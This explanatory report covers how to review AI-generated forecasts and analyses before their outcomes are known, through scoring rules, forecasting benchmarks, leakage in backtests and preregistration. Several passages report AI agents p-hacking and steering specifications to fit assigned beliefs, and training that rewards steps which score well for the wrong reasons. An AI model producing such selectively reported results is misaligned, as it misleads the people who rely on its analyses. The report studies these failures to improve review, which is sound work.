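# Judging AI-generated analyses by their process before the outcome is known

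## Process, outcome and the problem of judging early

Ex ante review means reviewing an analysis before anyone can know whether its conclusion is right. Banks do this when they examine a business plan before lending, and journal referees do it when they read a paper before other laboratories have tried to repeat the result. AI systems have made the task larger because they write forecasts, policy studies and research papers faster than people can check them. People still have to decide which ones to rely on, sometimes years before the outcome is known.

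The *outcome* of an analysis is the later event or known answer used to score its conclusion. Its *process* is the question, data, method and reasoning that led to the conclusion. A reviewer who judges an analysis ex ante, before the outcome is known, has only the process to go on. People trust process more often than they may notice. The research lab Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood, even though there were no earlier Webb telescopes to learn from.

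In this report, an AI-generated analysis is a document or result in which an AI system draws a conclusion from data and argument. A ten-year forecast counts, but a translation doesn't, because it draws no conclusion. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets up an ongoing public test in which language models estimate the probability of events, such as a rise of at least 10% in the monthly number of protests in Niger. Questions of this type have eight horizons, from 7 to 3,650 days. A forecast made today at the longest horizon can't be scored until late 2036.

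AI-generated policy assessments are also judged without waiting for an outcome. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich has AI agents fetch public data, run the statistics and write complete papers on whether a policy worked. The agents had produced 1,000 papers by April 2026, according to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026). A language model ranks these papers by comparing them in pairs, along with human-written papers from leading economics journals, which score far higher on average. Knowing the policy's true effect would settle whether a paper is right, but nobody observes that effect directly.

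An early example of machine-written research came from The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes up the results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's papers, chosen by people from a larger batch, to a workshop at a leading conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Nobody could tell from the scores whether its finding would hold if the experiments were repeated.

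Some flaws in an analysis can be found immediately. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the $290,000 price of a government report (Fortune, 2025). The report cited research papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, errors allegedly generated by AI. Anyone could have found them by looking up the references, without waiting to see how any policy fared.

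### Why one result settles so little

Suppose two AI systems forecast whether a small ferry line will still be running in two years, and that 70% of lines in its condition survive that long. One system works from the operator's accounts and the record of similar lines, and puts the chance at 70%. The other relies on an optimistic press release and puts it at 95%. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which Karger and colleagues also use. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

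The table below gives the scores, with a name for each combination of sound or unsound process and good or bad outcome. The names come from *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statistician Mark Otto in Amstat News.

| | Line still running (70 in 100) | Line closed (30 in 100) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound process, forecast 70% | Deserved win: 0.09 | Bad beat: 0.49 | 0.21 |
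| Unsound process, forecast 95% | Dumb luck: 0.0025 | Just deserts: 0.9025 | 0.27 |

Over many ferry lines the careful system comes out ahead. On any single line the careless one beats it seven times in ten, so a reviewer who looked at one result and nothing else would usually prefer the wrong system. (Separating the two by results alone takes a long run of resolved forecasts.)

Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people get the reward before anyone notices that the process was flawed, and then they repeat the process. Otto therefore wants good outcomes to get the same audit as bad ones, which rarely happens in practice. Poker players use "resulting" to mean judging a decision by how it turned out.

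### Outcome bias

Psychologists call the same habit outcome bias. The classic measurements are in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Outcome bias is hard to measure because a result can be good evidence about the decision. If a patient dies, for example, perhaps the surgeon overlooked something. Baron and Hershey therefore told their subjects everything the decision maker knew, including the probabilities, and then added the result. If ratings still varied with the result, the difference was due to bias.

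In the opening experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead, and the man recovers in one version and dies in the other. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) down to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

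The gap averaged 0.70 points across all the matched pairs. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%, and rated the two versions equally in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller.

In medical cases, subjects might suspect that the physician knew more than the description included. A later experiment ruled this out by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Subjects rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, on a scale from 30 to −30. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he took the sure $200. Subjects rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

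The last experiment is the most telling because, in one condition, better reasoning was followed by a worse outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing card decks for them both, where a red card would win each of them $20. One deck held 26 red cards and 26 black, and the other held an unknown mix. In this condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, returned the card and then switched to the known deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red ones, but less sense after a red card. So the classmate who lost had reasoned better than the one who won. After reading about two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

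Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the opening experiment whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 adults online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in 1988. Unlike the original students, most of them thought the outcome *should* count. Only 44 said it should not, and they also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Neither study included a version with no result, so it is unclear how much success raises ratings and how much failure lowers them.

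Reviewers should not always ignore outcomes. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the judge cannot see what the decision maker knew, especially when the decision maker has a motive to mislead evaluators about it. Outcomes also help people learn the probabilities in a series of similar decisions. Both points apply to AI systems, whose workings reviewers see only in part. Judging an analysis before its outcome is known therefore protects reviewers from outcome bias, but it also deprives them of evidence that might have exposed a hidden fault.

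A review done after the outcome is known can recover some of that protection. Otto describes how the poker player Annie Duke used to go over difficult hands with a group of leading players. Their rule was to explain the situation without revealing the choice made or how the hand ended.

### Why the outcome is often missing

The outcome often comes too late to help judge an analysis. The ideal test of a forecasting system, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), is to ask about future events and score the answers as the events resolve, which can take months or years. For multi-decade questions, such as the long-term consequences of vaccines, Ought describes gathering outcome data as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Until a prediction-market question resolves, ForecastBench scores each forecast against the human crowd's latest forecast. This is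 a sensible stopgap, but it rewards agreement with the crowd until the outcome is known.

Some conclusions can never be checked against an outcome. Archaeologists infer the age of the first stone tools from the age of the sediment around them, and nobody will ever see those tools being made. Other conclusions depend on counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened under a different choice. A policy evaluation, for example, estimates the difference between what happened under a policy and what would have happened in the same years without it, which nobody can observe. Baron and Hershey could tell their subjects what the rejected gamble would have paid only because they had invented the gamble. They note that in medicine the result of the option not taken is usually unknown.

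There can also be too few outcomes to judge by. Karger and colleagues mention the probability that someone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years, a question that yields one answer per decade. ForecastBench now releases 500 new questions every two weeks, but more questions do not always help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cautions that forecasts that differ only in their date can depend on one another. Eight forecasts of one share price at eight horizons therefore provide much less evidence than eight separate tests would.

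Testers who cannot wait for an outcome often backtest a model by asking it about events that have already resolved. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that the model may reproduce an outcome from its training text, in which case its answer is accurate but isn't a prediction. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks through the data a tester supplies from leaks already stored in the model. Cleaning the dataset removes only the first kind.

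Search tools also leak information about later events, even with a date limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of January 6, 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a tester in 2026 uses only questions with known answers, a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be included only if it has already happened.

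### Written reasoning and training by reward

When the outcome is unknown, the reasoning is the obvious thing to inspect, and AI systems produce a lot of it. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

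A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before or alongside its answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can use intermediate results in later steps. A model asked for 17 times 24, for example, may write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. A reviewer can check each step, but the written steps may not fully reflect the computation that produced the answer.

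Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, shapes both the reasoning and the answer. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks the answer against the correct one. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment applies to every token in an attempt, and its size depends on how far the attempt's score is above or below the average.

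If the grader checks only the final answer, and an attempt contains two errors that happen to cancel, training reinforces the errors along with everything else. Over many attempts, the effect of such dumb luck should fade, since bad steps usually lower the score. But training keeps reinforcing steps that reliably raise the score for the wrong reason. When no outcome exists to grade against, as with a ten-year forecast, developers who train by reward must use a substitute, such as a person's opinion of how good the analysis looks.

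### Three existing practices

Meteorologists developed forecast verification, which scores forecasts against what happened, using measures such as the Brier score. It provides direct evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but only once the outcomes are known.

In peer review, researchers read a manuscript from their own field, usually before publication, and advise an editor or committee on whether to accept it. They judge the question, the method and the argument, but seldom repeat the work.

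Process supervision trains or evaluates an AI system on the quality of its steps, while outcome supervision uses only the final result. Ought recommends process supervision for long-range tasks that lack outcome data. The method depends on someone being able to tell good steps from bad ones.

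## What scoring against outcomes can and cannot show

In 1884 J. P. Finley published the results of an experimental program of tornado forecasts in the central and eastern United States. More than 95% of the forecasts were correct, but that percentage mostly reflected how rare tornadoes are. A forecaster who answered "no tornado" every time would have scored even higher. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) calls the episode a signal event in the history of forecast verification.

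### Three ways for a forecast to be good

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three kinds of goodness. *Consistency* is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. *Quality* is the match between forecasts and events. *Value* is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

A forecast's quality, meaning how closely it matches what happens, can differ from its value to the people who use it. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high in quality but almost worthless. A weather model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots would do poorly on most standard scores, yet it could be very useful to someone writing the public forecast.

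A forecast's value also depends on the user. Suppose a ferry operator can pay $20,000 to move boats out of the way of a storm that would otherwise do $100,000 of damage. Moving them makes sense if the chance of the storm is above 20%. For an operator with cheaper boats, the threshold might be 60%. Each operator needs a stated probability to compare with their threshold, which "no storm expected" doesn't give them. In a passage Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Murphy called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency".

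Consistency is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, note that it is the only kind entirely under the forecaster's control, but that other people rarely have access to the forecaster's judgment. With a language model, it isn't clear what its "best judgment" would be, apart from the number it writes. A good scoring rule gets around this by giving the forecaster a reason to be honest. (Consistency checks test something different, which is whether answers to related questions fit together.)

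### Why honest probabilities score best

A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p but states q should expect a Brier score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only if q equals p, so stating any probability other than the one the forecaster believes makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*.

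Some reasonable-looking rules lack the property. One scores the difference between the probability and the result without squaring it, which rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so can expect a penalty of 0.42, but saying 100% lowers the expected penalty to 0.30. Another rule counts a forecast as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%, so 51% and 99% get the same credit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* lists several studies of AI forecasting that report this measure, and accepts it only as a sanity check.

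Even a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only in forecasters who want the best average score. Those who want to finish first have a reason to gamble. For example, a contest set before the 2024 US presidential election might include many questions about politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would allow for either party winning and would probably finish in the upper middle. A gambler could answer every question as if one party were certain to win, with a good chance of finishing first and a good chance of finishing near the bottom. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring answers to maximize the chance of winning. When an AI system leads a table of many systems, some of its lead is probably luck.

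### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score combines different strengths and weaknesses in one number. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. The following invented record of 100 forecasts illustrates the method.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |

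The first part measures *calibration*, which meteorologists call reliability. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, averaged over all the forecasts. Here the 30% forecasts match the observed frequency and the 90% forecasts are 10 points too high, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006.

*Resolution* measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Overall, 60% of the events happened. In the two groups, 80% and 30% happened, so resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Higher resolution improves the forecaster's score.

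*Uncertainty* depends only on the events. It is their overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is the calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty, 0.006 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.186.

A forecaster who said 60% every time would have perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.24. The uncertainty term is therefore the score someone would get by knowing only the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as the benchmark a useful forecast must beat. Meteorologists often report the improvement as a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to this benchmark. A skill score of 0 means no better than the base rate, and 1 means perfect. In this example it is 1 − 0.186/0.24, or about 0.23. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*,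 extends the split beyond the Brier score to strictly proper scores for questions with any finite number of possible answers.

Calibration is the measure people quote most, but it can mislead on its own. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a conclave that will elect one of 100 cardinals as pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the cardinals given 10% became pope, but is plainly more helpful. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this, at about 0.0085 for the second forecaster and 0.0099 for the first.

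Good overall calibration can also hide poor calibration in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

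A good average Brier score is weak evidence that a system can judge the chance of rare events, such as a dam failing or a bank collapsing. Suppose 50 questions have a base rate of 50% and another 50 have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly and states the base rate on the others averages about 0.125. A forecaster who states the base rate on the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.10, which is the better score because lower is better.

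### How many results it takes

A bad forecaster can score well on one question by luck, but luck should even out over many questions. We can use the Brier score to calculate how many questions that takes.

Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. If an event happens, their scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster is ahead by 0.07. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.49 and 0.36, so the better forecaster is behind by 0.13. On average, the better forecaster is ahead by 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question.

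The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.092, nine times the average gain. The *standard error* of the average difference over n independent questions is that standard deviation divided by the square root of n. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by luck 5% of the time if the forecasters were equally good. An average difference of 0.01 becomes significant after about 320 questions.

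Even 320 questions would detect the better forecaster only about half the time, because luck will push the observed difference above or below 0.01. An 80% chance of detection takes about 660. The required number also depends heavily on the gap between the two forecasts. If the weaker forecaster said 50%, the 320 would fall to about 80, and at 65% it would rise to about 1,300. These figures assume that the questions are independent, which real ones often are not, since a pandemic or a financial crisis can affect hundreds of answers at once.

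Outcome scoring therefore identifies bad forecasters well but takes a long time to rank good ones. The delay matters now that the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters in skill.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that pit AI systems, or bots, against ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then combined the professionals' answers into one team forecast and the ten best bots' answers into another. It chose those bots by their results on the questions that only bots had answered, which kept much of the luck in picking winners out of the comparison.

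The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
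| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring score had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so 99 questions were too few to show which team was better. A year earlier, 93 questions were enough to reveal a 20-point gap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time.

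Individual bots were weaker than the team. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and in summer four did. Adding more bots to the team helped only up to a point, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. An ordinary AI system may not forecast as well as the winning ten do together.

The other main evidence is ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues' public test, which uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, as its human standard. In an early comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026 that gap had nearly closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was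 statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It says this estimate grows less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new predictions in fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection, comparing the test to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

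A second objection is that a system can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by staying close to the current market price, which ForecastBench supplies. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price. None reliably beat it after an adjustment for the lucky winners that so many tests would produce, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. Two forecasters who stay near the market price will score about the same, even if one would forecast better than the other without it.

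A system can be useful even if it forecasts less accurately than the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions. The average of its forecasts and the market's was more accurate than the market's alone, so the system must have contributed something the traders had missed.

Together, these results put the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The Metaculus result is the stronger of the two because people and bots answered the same questions at the same time. But the spring questions had all resolved by May, and a typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Many of the analyses people want from AI are very different from forecasts like these.

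### Past questions and leaked answers

Backtests avoid the wait for outcomes, but the choice of questions can give away the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that in one widely used set of past questions, at least 3.8% had resolved ahead of their deadlines and so needed no forecasting. In another set, at least 10% had.

Some testers instead generate questions from old news reports, but news covers what happened much more than what didn't. One such dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers with no knowledge of the events got over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right by picking up on such patterns.

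A model's stated training cutoff is not a safe boundary either. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When a tester told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. Data can also be revised later. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the figures that a forecaster would have seen at the time.

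Testers can reduce these leaks by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test, and by using only events from after the model's *release*. The leaks may also affect all systems about equally and leave their ranking intact, and nobody has proved that they inflated the published results. Still, a good score on past questions deserves less trust than the same score in a live tournament.

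### Questions that scoring doesn't reach

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Policy advice depends on forecasts like this. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts in November 2026, though they had no up-to-date measurement.

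Testing conditional forecasts also requires more questions, because a forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, a tester needs about 1,600 questions to get 320 usable results.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the question a policymaker cares about. Suppose a recession makes voters angry, the Democrats win as a result, and the recession continues. "If the Democrats win, the economy will probably be bad" would then be a correct forecast, even though their victory did not harm the economy. The causal question is whether their victory made the economy worse than it would otherwise have been.

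An AI system can approach the causal question by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and checking whether the election still makes a difference when everything else stays the same. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for software. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. It's hard to see how anyone would score this method outside a simulated world that researchers can replay.

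A more ordinary obstacle is the wait for outcomes. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but a system can enter the main ranking 50 days after submission. The Cassi entry at the center of the parity debate is dated May 10, 2026, so its July score reflected about two months of events. Even if a system answered 320 ten-year questions tomorrow, it would be long obsolete by the time the outcomes showed how good it had been. Short-range success is some evidence of general skill, but forecasting that little will change often works over two months and rarely works over thirty years.

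Finally, many analyses are one of a kind. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.9025, which is very poor, but events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Alexander's case that forecasters misjudge AI rests on a series of such misses, year after year and all in the same direction, whereas a single policy assessment provides no such series.

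An AI-generated analysis may not include a probability, and a probability alone would not be enough for most readers. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. A reviewer can read those reasons before the outcome is known, but whether sound reasons go with accurate forecasts has to be tested.

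### What to borrow for early review

Forecasters adopted several habits so that they could be scored later, and these habits are useful even if no one ever scores the forecast. For example, an AI-written assessment might conclude that a new subsidy "should help rural ferry lines survive." No result could prove that wrong, so a reviewer can send it back and ask for a precise question, such as whether at least 40 of the 50 subsidized lines will be running at the end of 2029.

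The question then needs resolution criteria that settle, for example, whether a line that sails only in summer counts as running, which register decides, and whether a later correction to that register changes the answer. Vagueness has caused trouble on prediction platforms such as the betting site Polymarket, which has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. Writing the criteria also tends to reveal whether the analysis was about anything definite.

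The forecast also needs a stated probability, such as 65%, and a date stamp showing that it came before the result. The date stamp should be accompanied by a note of the model version and the information available to the model, so that a later reader can rule out a leak of the result.

The last item is a baseline, which is of some use on the day of the review. If 70% of similar lines survive without a subsidy, and they fail independently of one another, the chance that at least 40 of 50 survive is only about 8%. The assessment's figure is 65%. A reviewer who knows nothing about ferries can ask what evidence about the subsidy justifies such a large difference, and can judge the answer without waiting for 2029.

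## Fixing the question and the plan in advance

*Preregistration* is a dated public record of a study's question and analysis plan, made before anyone sees the results. It commits researchers to both, much as stating a probability before an event commits a forecaster. A reviewer who reads the plan at that stage can't be swayed by the results, which removes the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured.

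An editor can also hide the results of a finished study from its reviewers. The results then can't influence their judgment, but the author may already have tried several methods and kept the one with the best result.

### How a Registered Report works

A *Registered Report* is a journal article that reviewers assess before the results exist. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 295 journals had adopted the format by mid-2021, eight years after its introduction.

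Suppose a team wants to know whether a short nap improves memory. It first submits an introduction, any preliminary evidence and a full description of the proposed experiment. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method could answer it. If they think 40 volunteers are too few, they can ask for 200 while the change is still possible.

If the proposal passes, the journal accepts the article in principle, which means it promises to publish whatever the team finds as long as the team follows the agreed design. The team then runs the experiment and submits the finished paper. At this second stage, reviewers check only whether the team did what it proposed and interpreted the results responsibly. They can't reject the paper on the grounds that naps made no difference.

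The second stage matters because people depart from their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) assessed how closely early preregistered studies in psychology followed their plans. They accept that following a plan is sometimes impossible or unwise. But if researchers don't disclose a change, only readers who look up the plan will notice it.

### The evidence for Registered Reports

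*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) looked at the first hypothesis tested in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 Registered Reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% is hard to believe as a record of everything psychologists tried. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies that met this target would support only about 80% of them. Some failures must have gone unpublished, or some authors must have adjusted their analyses or hypotheses until they had a success to report.

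The 44% is harder to interpret, because the two groups of papers may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. *Registered Reports*, the introduction to an early collection of such articles, describes a 2013 call for proposals to repeat published studies in social psychology. People often repeat a study because they doubt it. The promise of publication may also attract researchers who expect to find nothing. Either tendency would lower the success rate even if the format did not change how researchers worked.

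Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) compared quality instead. They asked 353 researchers to review pairs of papers, each matching one of 29 Registered Reports with one of 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers shared a lead author with a Registered Report, and the rest were on similar topics in the same journal at about the same time. Reviewers rated the question and method before reading the results, then the analysis and findings, and finally the paper as a whole.

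Registered Reports scored higher on average than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. The difference was substantial for the rigor of the method and analysis. It was slight for the novelty of the question, and the results were also consistent with ordinary papers being slightly ahead there.

Errington acknowledges that nobody assigned papers to a format at random. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose Registered Reports. Matching papers by lead author partly addresses this, but the same person may save the format for their best-designed project. The ratings are also opinions about rigor, and they don't show whether the findings were true. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek, 2022) proposed a randomized trial, which would address the selection problem.

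### Hundreds of analyses in an hour

An analyst who runs many tests will eventually find something by luck. Suppose an analyst tests 20 effects that don't exist, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 tests, it is over 99%.

The standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result must pass a threshold of 0.25%, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5%. This works only if the analyst counts every test. If an analyst runs 20, forgets the 17 least promising and corrects for only the remaining three, the overall chance of a false positive is about 29%.

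The same problem arises with a single question, because there are many defensible ways to analyze it. A *specification* is one complete set of choices about the data, the variables and the statistical model. P-hacking is trying specifications until one gives a significant result and reporting only that one. Specifications of one question overlap, so trying 20 of them usually produces fewer false positives than running 20 independent tests, but still more than running a single test.

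People run out of time and patience for trying many specifications, but AI systems can do it quickly and cheaply. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each AI agent fitted 100 specifications and chose one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four leading AI agents for a compelling finding in simulated data that contained no real effects. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for an analyst with a fixed plan. Reporting the best of 15 independent tests would give a rate of 54%, and reaching 98% would take about 76 tests. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but the corrections failed because the agents had looked at the data before deciding which tests to count.

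Miao and colleagues studied a less direct kind of pressure. They gave agents the same data, told them all to analyze it rigorously, and gave each a short statement of belief, for example that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, or that it increases support. The agents' estimates tended to follow their assigned beliefs, and the gap between opposing agents was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes.

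The agents' records show how the gap arose. After the first ten specifications, agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results. One agent then took a negative association as evidence that immigration reduces support. Another attributed essentially the same association to differences between countries and added controls for them. Both responses are defensible, so they are hard to detect. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reported analyses, and a majority of human experts found none in 31 of the 40 they checked. The reviewers saw a description of the chosen specification, but not the other 99.

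Stated beliefs don't always have this effect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration question and found that telling two newer agents to hold an anti-immigration view barely changed their average estimates. The results may differ partly because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, while Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one. Gunsilius and colleagues also think the latest models resist this kind of steering.

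Instructions to look for support are more dangerous. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets. Agents told to aggressively seek confirmation supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible, depending on the dataset. Excluding the third of analyses that an AI auditor rejected narrowed the gap but did not close it.

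### What a binding plan contains

A plan has to cover the later choices as well as the question. Bertran and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, and the conclusions still diverged. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap between beliefs when they fixed the quantity in advance.

The table shows what an AI analyst might commit to before studying whether a subsidy kept ferry lines running.

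| Part of the plan | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the subsidy raise the share of lines still running after two years? | Switching to passenger numbers because they look better |
| Data cut-off | Use the ferry register as it stood on September 30, 2026. | Waiting for a more favorable revision |
| Exclusions | Leave out lines that opened less than a year before the subsidy. | Dropping awkward cases |
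| Model specification | Compare subsidized and unsubsidized lines of similar length and traffic, using the attached formula. | Trying many comparisons |
| Number of runs | Run the named AI model five times with the attached prompt, and report every run. | Keeping only the best run |
| Stopping rule | Stop after five runs and add no more data. | Continuing until a result is significant |
| Decision rule | Say the subsidy helped only if the middle estimate is at least 5 percentage points and statistically significant. | Presenting a weak result as support |
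| Time stamp | Lodge the plan with an outside registry before the analyst receives the data. | Rewriting the plan afterwards |

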